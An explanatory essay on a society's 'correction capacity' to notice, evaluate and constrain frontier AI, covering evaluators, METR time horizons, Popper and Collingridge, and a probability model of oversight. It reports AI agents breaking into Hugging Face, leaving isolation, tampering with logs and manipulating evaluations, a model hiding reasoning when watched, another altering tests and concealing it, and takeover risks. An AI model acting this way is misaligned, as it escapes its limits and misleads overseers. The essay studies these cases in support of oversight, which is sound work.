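# A society's capacity to notice, evaluate and constrain frontier AI systems

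## Frontier AI systems and the bodies that check them

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. A handful of companies build these systems, and hundreds of millions of people use them to write, program and look things up, and increasingly to complete whole pieces of work. Since 2023, governments and private organisations have set up bodies that test these systems for faults and dangerous abilities. These bodies, and how much developers let them see, strongly affect how well a society can find out that a frontier system is going wrong, judge the evidence and change what the developer builds or releases.

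The policy sense of "frontier" owes much to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies. They defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to put public safety at severe risk. (A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks.) Because nobody can reliably predict which models will turn out to be dangerous, the definition includes models in which no one has yet found a dangerous ability. It excludes narrow programs, such as one that only searches for toxic molecules, even if they are dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that the definition was too imprecise for use in regulation. The plainer sense of "frontier", the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, avoids the argument over what counts as dangerous.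 It also covers models that exist only inside a laboratory.

Many frontier systems now work as agents. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes agents as systems that complete multi-step tasks on a user's behalf, whereas chatbots only answer questions. Both use the same kind of model, but an agent's developer wraps the model in software called a scaffold, which lets it run programs or browse the web and feeds the result of each action back to it. To fix a bug, for instance, an agent reads the code, edits it, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again until the tests pass or its budget runs out.

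### From training to release

A developer first trains a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text, adjusting the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. It has driven gains in coding and mathematics, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, and is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction.

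AI companies often use a new model internally before releasing it to the public, a stage known as internal deployment. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez reports that Anthropic had three internal models in autumn 2026 that were better than any public one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the making of better AI.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at list prices, in October 2026. Agents working on their own succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. So a frontier system may already be helping to build its successor while nobody outside the company knows it exists.

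Developers tend to release models to the public in stages. When OpenAI announced its flagship model of September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*, it offered the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day. Paying ChatGPT users and programmers who build their own products on the model were to follow within days. With a major release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which sets out test results and safeguards. In the card for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" for AI self-improvement on its own scale of dangerous capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model OpenAI has released that is rated "High" for self-improvement.

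A model can become more capable after release, because outside programmers keep writing better scaffolds for it. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the best scaffold in late 2024 raised success on a standard software test by almost 40% over the model alone.

### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do. The simplest kind resembles an exam. The UK AI Security Institute wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions on topics such as experimental design, and had people with doctorates or comparable experience answer them to set a baseline. These experts scored 38%. Models scored lower in 2022, passed the baseline at the start of 2024, and by 2025 exceeded it by up to 60%.

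A model's high test score does not show whether its knowledge would help someone do something dangerous, so evaluators also run trials with people. In one of the Institute's studies, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of producing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

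Both of these measure capability, but other evaluations look at conduct. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. OpenAI reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. These are a developer's figures about its own product, which is one reason for others to run tests too.

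### Who does the checking

Developers test their own models first and see far more than anyone else does. The leading American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), xAI, Meta and Microsoft. In China, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI make strong models that anyone can download.

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It researches the risks of advanced AI and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. Its tests cover areas such as cyberattacks, chemistry and the skills a model would need to evade human control.

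Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). CAISSI is part of the Commerce Department and tests models under agreements with their developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can test the models' underlying abilities. When the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*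 (2026) reported that by November the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator, whereas AISI and CAISI are mainly testing bodies. The Office supervises how providers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the best-known independent evaluator. It is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, and split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Its money comes mainly from private philanthropies, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, specialises in tests for deception, especially "scheming", in which a model pursues its own aim while hiding it from the people in charge.

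### How fast the systems improve

METR is also the source of the most widely quoted measure of progress, the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to carry out self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the humans needed. The curve has the form

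p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) the agent's chance of completing it, and β a number that says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter: if β were 1, it would be a quarter of h.

The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people timed have about as little context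 as a new hire or a freelancer, so an experienced employee would usually need less time.

The growth has been very fast. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the first ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from five to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR later warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

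On November 20, 2026, METR released a new version with tasks that take people far longer, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Both figures are second-hand, from the news site The Information, but they fit the earlier ones. Going from 12 hours in February to about 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months, though the two values come from different sets of tasks.

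Most other recent estimates also put the doubling time at about four months. Newsroom America notes that the earlier version of METR's chart showed this rate. AISI calculated 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* in May 2026, and Anthropic gave a figure of "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* that June. At that pace the horizon grows eightfold in a year.

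The slower estimates of the doubling time are mostly older. METR's first, from March 2025, was about seven months for the period since 2019, or slightly more than a threefold increase each year. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives about eight months for cyber tasks, which AISI describes as an upper bound.

A more serious disagreement is whether any of this carries over to ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that it largely doesn't. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds far shorter horizons on real research tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% reliability grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. The data seem to support him on the level of ability. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 46% of research tasks that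 would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50% horizon at a few hours at most, far less than a week.

The same data support him less on the rate of growth. OpenAI reports that the agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October. The later tasks were twice as long, so if the mix of work stayed comparable, the length of task that the agents complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

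METR's own update points to a similar unevenness. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So four months is a fair estimate of the doubling time for work that a computer can mark, but it is probably too short for work that requires judgement.

The pace of AI improvement may be rising. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called that number very uncertain.

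Outsiders can do little to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Other arrangements carry similar restrictions. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR test the model and read its raw chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. But METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published. Anthropic has since said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers, which would make them embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. For now, this kind of access depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community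 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out.

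## What correction capacity means

If evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, the developer decides which of its mistakes other people can correct. A society may also want to be able to correct the mistakes a developer doesn't reveal, but this ability has no standard definition or name. Several writers proposed terms for something close to it in 2026, and they differ mostly in where they expect correction to fail.

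### Terms in use

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the plainest term, society's "error-correcting capacity", for the means by which people and institutions find, dispute and correct mistakes. They worry that AI can weaken those means while also making mistakes. For example, an office might have an employee sign off every recommendation from an AI system. If the employee has no time to check the recommendations, or no authority to reject them, the office has what Kasneci and Kasneci call "fictional human oversight". Their article is a perspective piece that draws on other people's research, so it explains how such a decline would work but doesn't estimate how common it is.

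Tran (2026), in *Who Can Change Course?*, starts from public bodies that commit themselves to an AI system and may later need to change their minds. Tran's term is "collective learning capacity", which has five conditions. Institutions must be able to:

- recognise and retain relevant knowledge;
- pass it on to other institutions;
- protect people whose objections could change a decision;
- authorise a correction;
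- keep a workable alternative or exit.

Two further concepts connect these conditions. "Authoritative corrigibility" is the capacity to get a well-supported objection to someone who can change what happens. It requires a way to record the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned reply that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that reply. "Retained option value" is a body's remaining ability to change course after it has committed money and staff. A tested move to another supplier is good evidence of this ability, while a termination clause in a contract is weaker evidence because it may be impossible to use.

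Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. In one, an oversight committee can order the hospital to suspend its AI system, but the hospital has no safe way of working without it. The other could switch systems easily, but nobody there has a duty to consider a complaint. Neither hospital can effectively correct a problem with its system, and each needs a different remedy. Tran's five conditions are theoretical proposals drawn from a review of 72 works. The published indicators Tran examined for the United States, China and France contain a good deal of information about resources but almost none about whether anyone could correct a decision or leave a supplier.

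A third term, corrigibility, comes from technical research on AI and originally described a machine that lets people correct it. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies it to institutions, as one of six dimensions on which to judge how a society governs AI:

- Legitimacy: whether the arrangement justifies its decisions in terms that the people bound by them could reasonably accept.
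- Accountability: whether an independent body can see what the overseen party does, demand an explanation and impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: whether someone outside has the authority to correct, constrain or halt the AI system.
- Non-domination: whether the people affected can effectively contest decisions.
- Subsidiarity: whether authority sits at the lowest level that can use it well.
- Institutional resilience: whether the arrangement bends under stress without collapsing, and has no single point of failure.

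Rost rated six arrangements as they stood in early 2026. The six include the nuclear inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because people often propose them as a model for AI.

| Dimension | Sentencing software in US courts | US regulation of AI medical devices (FDA) | EU AI Act | IAEA inspections | UK AISI | AI companies' voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
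| Legitimacy | strained | adequate | strained | adequate | strained | failing |
| Accountability | strained | strong | strained | strong | adequate | failing |
| Corrigibility | adequate | strong | adequate | strained | failing | strained |
| Non-domination | strained | adequate | strained | strained | strained | failing |
| Subsidiarity | adequate | adequate | adequate | strong | adequate | strained |
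| Resilience | adequate | strained | adequate | adequate | strained | failing |

The widest gap in the corrigibility row is between the US Food and Drug Administration, which can recall a device, and AISI, which cannot compel a developer to disclose, change or withhold anything. The ratings are one analyst's judgements, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses. Readers cannot tell from the sample whether the lower ratings come from the AI's power or from weak institutions, because the most capable systems in it are also subject to the fewest laws.

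### A working definition

We can borrow from all three to define correction capacity as a society's lasting ability to notice, evaluate and constrain frontier AI systems in time, without relying on the goodwill of the systems or their developers.

Noticing means getting information about a fault, a dangerous capability or an incident to someone who could act on it. If an engineer spots a fault and tells nobody, the society has not noticed it. Evaluating means judging that information, and the developer's own claims, well enough to decide what to do, which may be to carry on. Tran considers keeping a system after review consistent with corrigibility, provided that the reviewing body documents its reasons and can revisit them. Constraining ranges from taking one tool away from an agent to halting a training run.

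A society's correction capacity extends beyond its government. Courts, newspapers, universities, insurers and large customers can supply part of it, and so can a developer's own employees when they are free to speak.

Correction capacity is an ability, so a society can have it without using it. Tran points out that an institution may keep a sound route for correction through years in which nothing goes wrong. Not every cancelled project shows that the route works, since a hospital might drop an AI system because its budget shrank, without learning anything about the system.

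"In time" means while people can still repair the harm. The relevant quantity is the correction cycle, the time from the start of a problem to an effective remedy. Suppose a fault takes three months to notice, two to evaluate, one to decide on and two to fix. If the length of task that frontier systems can complete doubles every four months, it will have quadrupled over those eight months, and the remedy may be for a system that its developer has already replaced. Some delays are useful, though. A month-long review may prevent a mistake that would take a year to undo. Tran calls friction "productive" when it brings out evidence or keeps an option open.

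Rost's table rates the companies' voluntary commitments higher for corrigibility than AISI, because companies can and sometimes do delay or restrict their own models. Rost concedes that another reviewer could call this "failing", since no institution can force them to. Under the working definition's clause about good will, "failing" is the right rating. Voluntary restraint is welcome and may prevent a great deal of harm, but a society that depends on it has no way to constrain a developer that disagrees. The same is true of a society that depends on an AI system happening to cooperate with its testers.

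"Lasting" is probably the hardest requirement to meet, because overseers lose staff, money and political support. Rost rates the FDA's power to correct as strong but its resilience as only strained, partly because the agency lost about 15% of its workforce while submissions were rising. AISI exists by ministerial decision rather than by law, and its mandate changed twice in 15 months. So a society has to apply the same steps to its overseers as to AI by noticing when they are weakening, judging how much it matters, and rebuilding them while people who know how to do the work are still around. Using AI can add to this weakening, as Kasneci and Kasneci argue. The extreme case would be gradual disempowerment, the hypothesis that people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them.

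### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Karl Popper put the correction of mistakes at the centre of politics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he argued that thinkers since Plato were wrong to ask who should rule. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts, he wanted to ask instead how to organise institutions so that "bad or incompetent rulers can be prevented from doing too much damage". On this view, democracy is valuable because it lets people remove a government without violence. In *From the archives* (1988), Popper thought that people who have lived under a government have at least some basis for judging it, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right.

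Applied to AI, Popper's approach would be to ask how a society gets rid of a system that turns out badly, whoever made it. Asking which company or model deserves trust is like asking who should rule, the question Popper wanted to replace.

Popper favored clear political responsibility and piecemeal reform. He disliked proportional representation because coalition governments leave voters unsure whom to blame, so nobody treats an election defeat as a judgment on their record. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he overlooked how divided government in the United States has the same effect.) Responsibility for an AI agent can be unclear in a similar way, since one company may supply the model, another the scaffold, and a third may use them in its business. Popper thought reform should be piecemeal because a government that changes one institution at a time can see what the change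 did and adjust it, while one that remakes everything at once cannot tell which change caused which effect. Sweeping plans also tend to need authoritarian power, which suppresses criticism and deprives the planners of the feedback they need.

Popper held that everything should stay open to revision except the arrangement that lets people dismiss a government, which no majority, however large, should be able to abolish. The requirement that correction capacity be lasting follows the same reasoning. A society can tolerate many bad decisions about AI as long as none of them removes its means of reversing the others.

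In "The Science of 'Muddling Through'" (1959), an article on public administration, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that officials cannot compare every option against every value, and in practice do not try. They consider a few options close to existing policy, take a small step, look at the result and take another. Because each step resembles earlier ones, officials can predict its effects better and undo it faster if it goes wrong.

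Lindblom's method works well if the world stays roughly the same between steps. Frontier AI strains that assumption. If the time horizon of AI systems doubles every four months, a regulator who revises a rule once a year faces systems with a time horizon eight times longer than at the last revision. The method would then need either much shorter intervals between revisions or a way to make developers move in smaller steps.

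David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology who built on Popper, gave the problem its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know that it has or will have harmful effects and are able to change it. These conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, when people could still control the technology, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

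Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Now everyone knows the harms, but other technologies and habits have grown around the car, so changing it means changing them too. Collingridge called this interdependence entrenchment.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that people learn about a technology's harms late because its effects show only once they build it into products, use it widely and arrange other things around it. These same steps entrench the technology.

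Collingridge thought better forecasting was hopeless, so he focused on keeping decisions easy to correct. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake costs little and is quick to undo. Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they use his remedies. These included keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, making experts less dogmatic, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that depend on specialised and expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, which a handful of companies train in enormous data centres, is close to the pattern he warned against.

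Croy reasonably objects that ease of correction costs money, and that deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely and how severe the mistakes will be, which is the foresight Collingridge ruled out. In 1908 nobody could have priced a system for monitoring exhaust fumes either. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money will have been wasted. When a problem is urgent, it can also be reasonable to accept a less flexible solution. Croy adds that prediction is a matter of degree, and he would settle for a weaker rule that some of the options under development should always be easy to correct.

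On balance, that last point strengthens the case for correction capacity in AI. Nobody can forecast what frontier systems will do to society as a whole, but evaluators can already measure some dangerous abilities before release, such as skill at cyberattacks. Being able to measure these is enough to justify spending on correction, though not to determine how much to spend.

The two sides of the dilemma may also be closer together in time for AI than for cars. During internal deployment, a model can become part of how a company works before any outsider has information about it. A single model is fairly easy to withdraw while its predecessor still runs, but dependence on such models in general becomes hard to reverse once a firm has dismissed the people who used to do the work or forgotten how they did it.

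### Neighbouring ideas

Correction capacity is easy to confuse with a model's corrigibility. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) traces the technical idea of corrigibility to Soares and colleagues, who defined it as an agent's cooperation with attempts to correct it, including shutdown, even when it has incentives to resist. A perfectly corrigible model obeys whoever controls it, so society gains nothing if that is a reckless company. Rost therefore also requires that identifiable human institutions hold the authority to override the model, and that using this authority not take abilities they lack. Technical research on corrigibility still matters because corrigible models would be much easier to constrain, but it provides only part of a society's correction capacity.

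Correction capacity also differs from general state capacity, which is the power to raise taxes, enforce laws and run services. A state may be good at all of these and still have no one who can understand an evaluation of a frontier model. Rost reports that 14 of the EU's 27 member states had named no national authority under the AI Act by the relevant deadline, although the EU includes some of the best-run governments in the world. People outside the state can also do much of the noticing.

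The concept closest to correction capacity is adaptation, which Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* as reducing the expected harm from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. They divide the path to harm into five stages: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact. In their example, a criminal tries to steal a company's secrets using phishing emails written by a model. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or put false documents on its servers to make the stolen files less useful. These measures leave the model unchanged. Constraining AI systems mostly happens earlier, by limiting which systems companies develop and who can use them.

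Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can keep assessing risks, choosing responses and checking whether they worked. Such a society needs much of the same information as one with correction capacity. Harm also spreads more slowly in a well-adapted society, so it has more time to respond. But a society could be resilient in this sense without having any influence over what developers build.

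Constraint also has a limit. Bernardi and colleagues point out that as training costs fall, more people can build a system of any given ability. They cite an estimate that the computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and a rival's claim to match it for a tenth of that two years later. Controls on a fixed level of ability would eventually have to reach small firms and even individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Controls on the most capable systems of the moment may stay feasible for longer, because few organisations can build those. This is a reason to define correction capacity by the frontier. Falling costs also mean that a society has only a limited time to constrain a particular ability before it must rely on adaptation.

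Prevention tries to stop a harm from happening, whereas correction assumes that some mistakes will get through. The two overlap when a test before release leads a developer to hold back a dangerous model, which prevents the harm and corrects the decision to release. The difference matters when the first serious failure would be irreversible, because a society could not repair the harm afterwards. It would have to prevent that failure or act on the smaller faults that come before it.

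### Four imagined societies

A definition should work in extreme cases, such as a society that sees every fault in its AI systems but cannot act. Its developers publish each fault within the hour and its universities explain it correctly, but nobody has the authority to order a change. Tran's advisory panels are a milder example, because they raise awareness but their findings never reach the people who control contracts and deployment. Giving this society a regulator might not be enough. If its banks and hospitals cannot work without an AI system, a stop order would do so much damage that the regulator would hesitate to issue one, like the committee in Tran's first hospital.

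Another society can stop any AI system but doesn't hear about problems that would justify doing so. A minister can switch off every data centre, but employees fear for their jobs if they complain, testers have signed agreements not to talk, and trade secrets keep inspectors out. The minister never uses the switch, so from the outside this society looks just like one whose AI is safe. Tran describes such cases as possible "systematic false negatives", in which a system seems successful because the adverse evidence never entered the decision.

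Checking AI only with copies of the same AI can leave faults undetected, because copies of a model tend to share its blind spots. A developer could run a thousand copies as inspectors, and they would read faster than people and never get bored, but they could all miss the same fault. Suppose that each inspector misses a given kind of fault 20% of the time. Three inspectors whose errors are independent would all miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Three that always err together would all miss it 20% of the time, so the second and third would make people more confident without catching any more faults. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) warns that agreement among AI agents may be weak evidence if they share a model and its training data. It recommends using inspectors from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having them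 record their judgements before they see one another's.

The inspectors might also share an aim, which is a greater danger than shared error because the society would then rely on the system's good will, and the definition excludes that. Törnberg recounts that in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, OpenAI's agents organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations.

Rost argues that courts, regulators and public debate normally back one another up, so that when one fails another may still work, but only while people in each of them can understand what they oversee. Rost calls this condition "cognitive comparability". If AI systems become far more capable than their overseers, these checks begin to weaken together, because they all depend on that human understanding. AI inspectors can still be very useful to such a society, but it needs a way to test them that doesn't rely on the model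 under inspection, such as planting known faults to see whether the inspectors report them.

The hardest case is a society that leaves every stop order to a single ruler whom nobody can remove. If the ruler is well informed, listens to good scientists and acts within a day, this society might for a while correct AI faster than any democracy. It would fully satisfy a definition that mentioned only noticing, evaluating and constraining.

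It fails to fit two other words in the definition. The ability belongs to the ruler, not the society, which cannot correct the ruler's mistakes about AI or stop the ruler from using AI against it. Popper thought that even a benevolent dictator robs everyone else of their responsibility. The ability is also unlikely to last, because it depends on one person's judgement, health and friendships, and a developer that wants to escape control needs to win over only that person. Officials learn what the ruler dislikes hearing, so less information reaches the ruler, as Popper expected of authoritarian planning.

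Emergency powers pose a smaller version of the same problem. Someone may need the authority to halt a system overnight, but emergency measures tend to become normal and expand, according to the philosopher Giorgio Agamben, whom Rost cites. A power to stop AI quickly therefore fits the definition better if it expires, or if a court or parliament has to confirm it soon afterwards.

### The chain as a calculation

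Noticing, evaluating and constraining form a chain, and a rough calculation shows how much each link matters. Let p₁ be the chance that a society notices a given serious fault, p₂ the chance that it evaluates the fault correctly once it has noticed, and p₃ the chance that it constrains the system in time once it has done both. The chance of correcting the fault is then

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If the links had illustrative values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the society would correct only about a third of its serious faults, even though each link seems reasonably good on its own.

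| Case | Noticing | Evaluating | Constraining in time | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| Perfect noticing | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Perfect evaluating | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Better constraining | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.44 |

Perfecting noticing, the strongest link, barely helps. Raising constraining, the weakest, from 0.5 to 0.7 does almost as much as making evaluation flawless, which no society will ever manage. Adding 0.1 to one link raises the total by 0.1 times the product of the other two, which is 0.035 for noticing, 0.045 for evaluating and 0.063 for constraining. No amount of testing and reporting can lift the total above 0.5 while constraining stays at 0.5. But if constraining is also by far the most expensive link to improve, the money may do more good elsewhere.

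The first two imagined societies each have a zero in the chain, so their other strengths don't help. The society that lets AI check itself has a different problem. It doesn't know the values in its own chain, and it believes that p₂ is close to one because a thousand inspectors agree.

The links also affect one another, because noticing a fault a month earlier gives a society another month to act. Better noticing can therefore raise p₃ as well. If perfect noticing raised p₃ from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance of correction would be 0.42 instead of 0.35. Early warning thus helps more than the simple product indicates, as long as someone has the power to use the extra time.

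The formula leaves out false alarms. A government that halted every system at the first rumour would score a perfect 1, but it would lose the benefits of those systems. It would also soon lose the public support that its power to halt anything depends on. So good evaluation also has to clear the systems that are working properly, which P does not measure, and do it quickly enough that people keep accepting the checks.

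## The argument for preserving it, and the objections

Keeping all three links of the chain in working order costs money and political effort every year, including years in which no frontier system does anything wrong. Someone who sees no particular danger in today's systems may reasonably ask why a society should pay for it. The answer is an argument with four premises:

1. Developers and regulators will fail to foresee some serious faults in frontier AI systems.
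2. People can repair many of these faults if they find them early.
3. Finding and repairing them depends partly on people outside the developer.
4. A society can lose this outside capacity, and rebuilding it is slow.

If all four hold, a society that waits for a known hazard before building correction capacity will be too late to correct some serious faults. Safety therefore requires preserving that capacity even when nobody can name a hazard. A town similarly keeps its fire brigade through quiet years because it cannot recruit and train one while a building burns. The argument requires serious faults to be likely enough and harmful enough to justify the expense, but it does not require a disaster to be likely.

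### Faults that nobody foresees

The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, an article from the early days of ChatGPT, that AI's dangers are hard to predict because its progress is hard to predict. Researchers once got a model that had completely failed certain logic and mathematics questions to answer them almost perfectly only by training it for longer. People observe only the abilities they test for, so a model may have others. An agent that learned to play the strategy game Diplomacy also unexpectedly learned to deceive its human opponents.

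Much simpler systems also surprise their makers. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe one in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions in the company's tests relied partly on treatment having already begun.

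A careful developer might still foresee enough. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers write safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. A safety case for an AI agent could list the ways the agent might do serious harm and show, for each, that the agent lacks the ability or that the controls around it would stop the attempt. Writing one forces a developer to make unstated assumptions explicit, and probably prevents many faults.

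But a safety case contains no evidence about a hazard its writers left off the list. The Hugging Face break-in shows how easily they could leave one off. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recount in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI had roughly 1,200 agents working on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. A safety case that took the isolation for granted would have examined each agent on its own.

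The evidence in a safety case can also mislead. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. Good behaviour in such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

Even excellent safety cases would miss some faults. If each frontier system had only a 2% chance of a serious fault that its safety case missed, and the faults were independent, the chance that at least one of 30 systems had such a fault would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. That is enough to support the first premise. Someone other than the writer has to check a safety case, so a society that relied on safety cases would need outside evaluators even more than it does now.

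### Repair, and failures that are final

People have often repaired technology after it went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading probably contributed to. The crash led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically. AI incidents have so far been repairable too. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on the board of OpenAI's foundation and a former head of safety at CAISI, said in October 2026 that the Hugging Face break-in and similar events had caused "very small-scale harms", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

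Repairing a neural network is less dependable than correcting a line of code, though. In an interview with Persuasion, the AI theorist Nate Soares cites users' reports of a model that altered a program's tests instead of fixing the program. When they complained, it apologised, then did it again and concealed what it had done. Soares attributes this to developers growing such systems rather than designing their behaviour piece by piece. The repairs that a society can count on are therefore crude, such as taking away a tool or going back to an older model, but nobody needs to understand the fault before making them.

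Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, his co-author on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe that the failure they fear most could not be repaired. A developer can test its safety methods only on systems too weak to overpower humanity. When it eventually builds one that is strong enough, the methods must work on the first attempt, because if they fail, nobody will be able to try again. In a TED talk, Yudkowsky called this the "first critical try" and thought it a lot to ask of unprecedented engineering. People normally master difficult technologies by failing and trying again, and the second premise relies on their being able to do so.

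Christiano developed a version of this worry in his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. In the text he published with Wiblin, he sees a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

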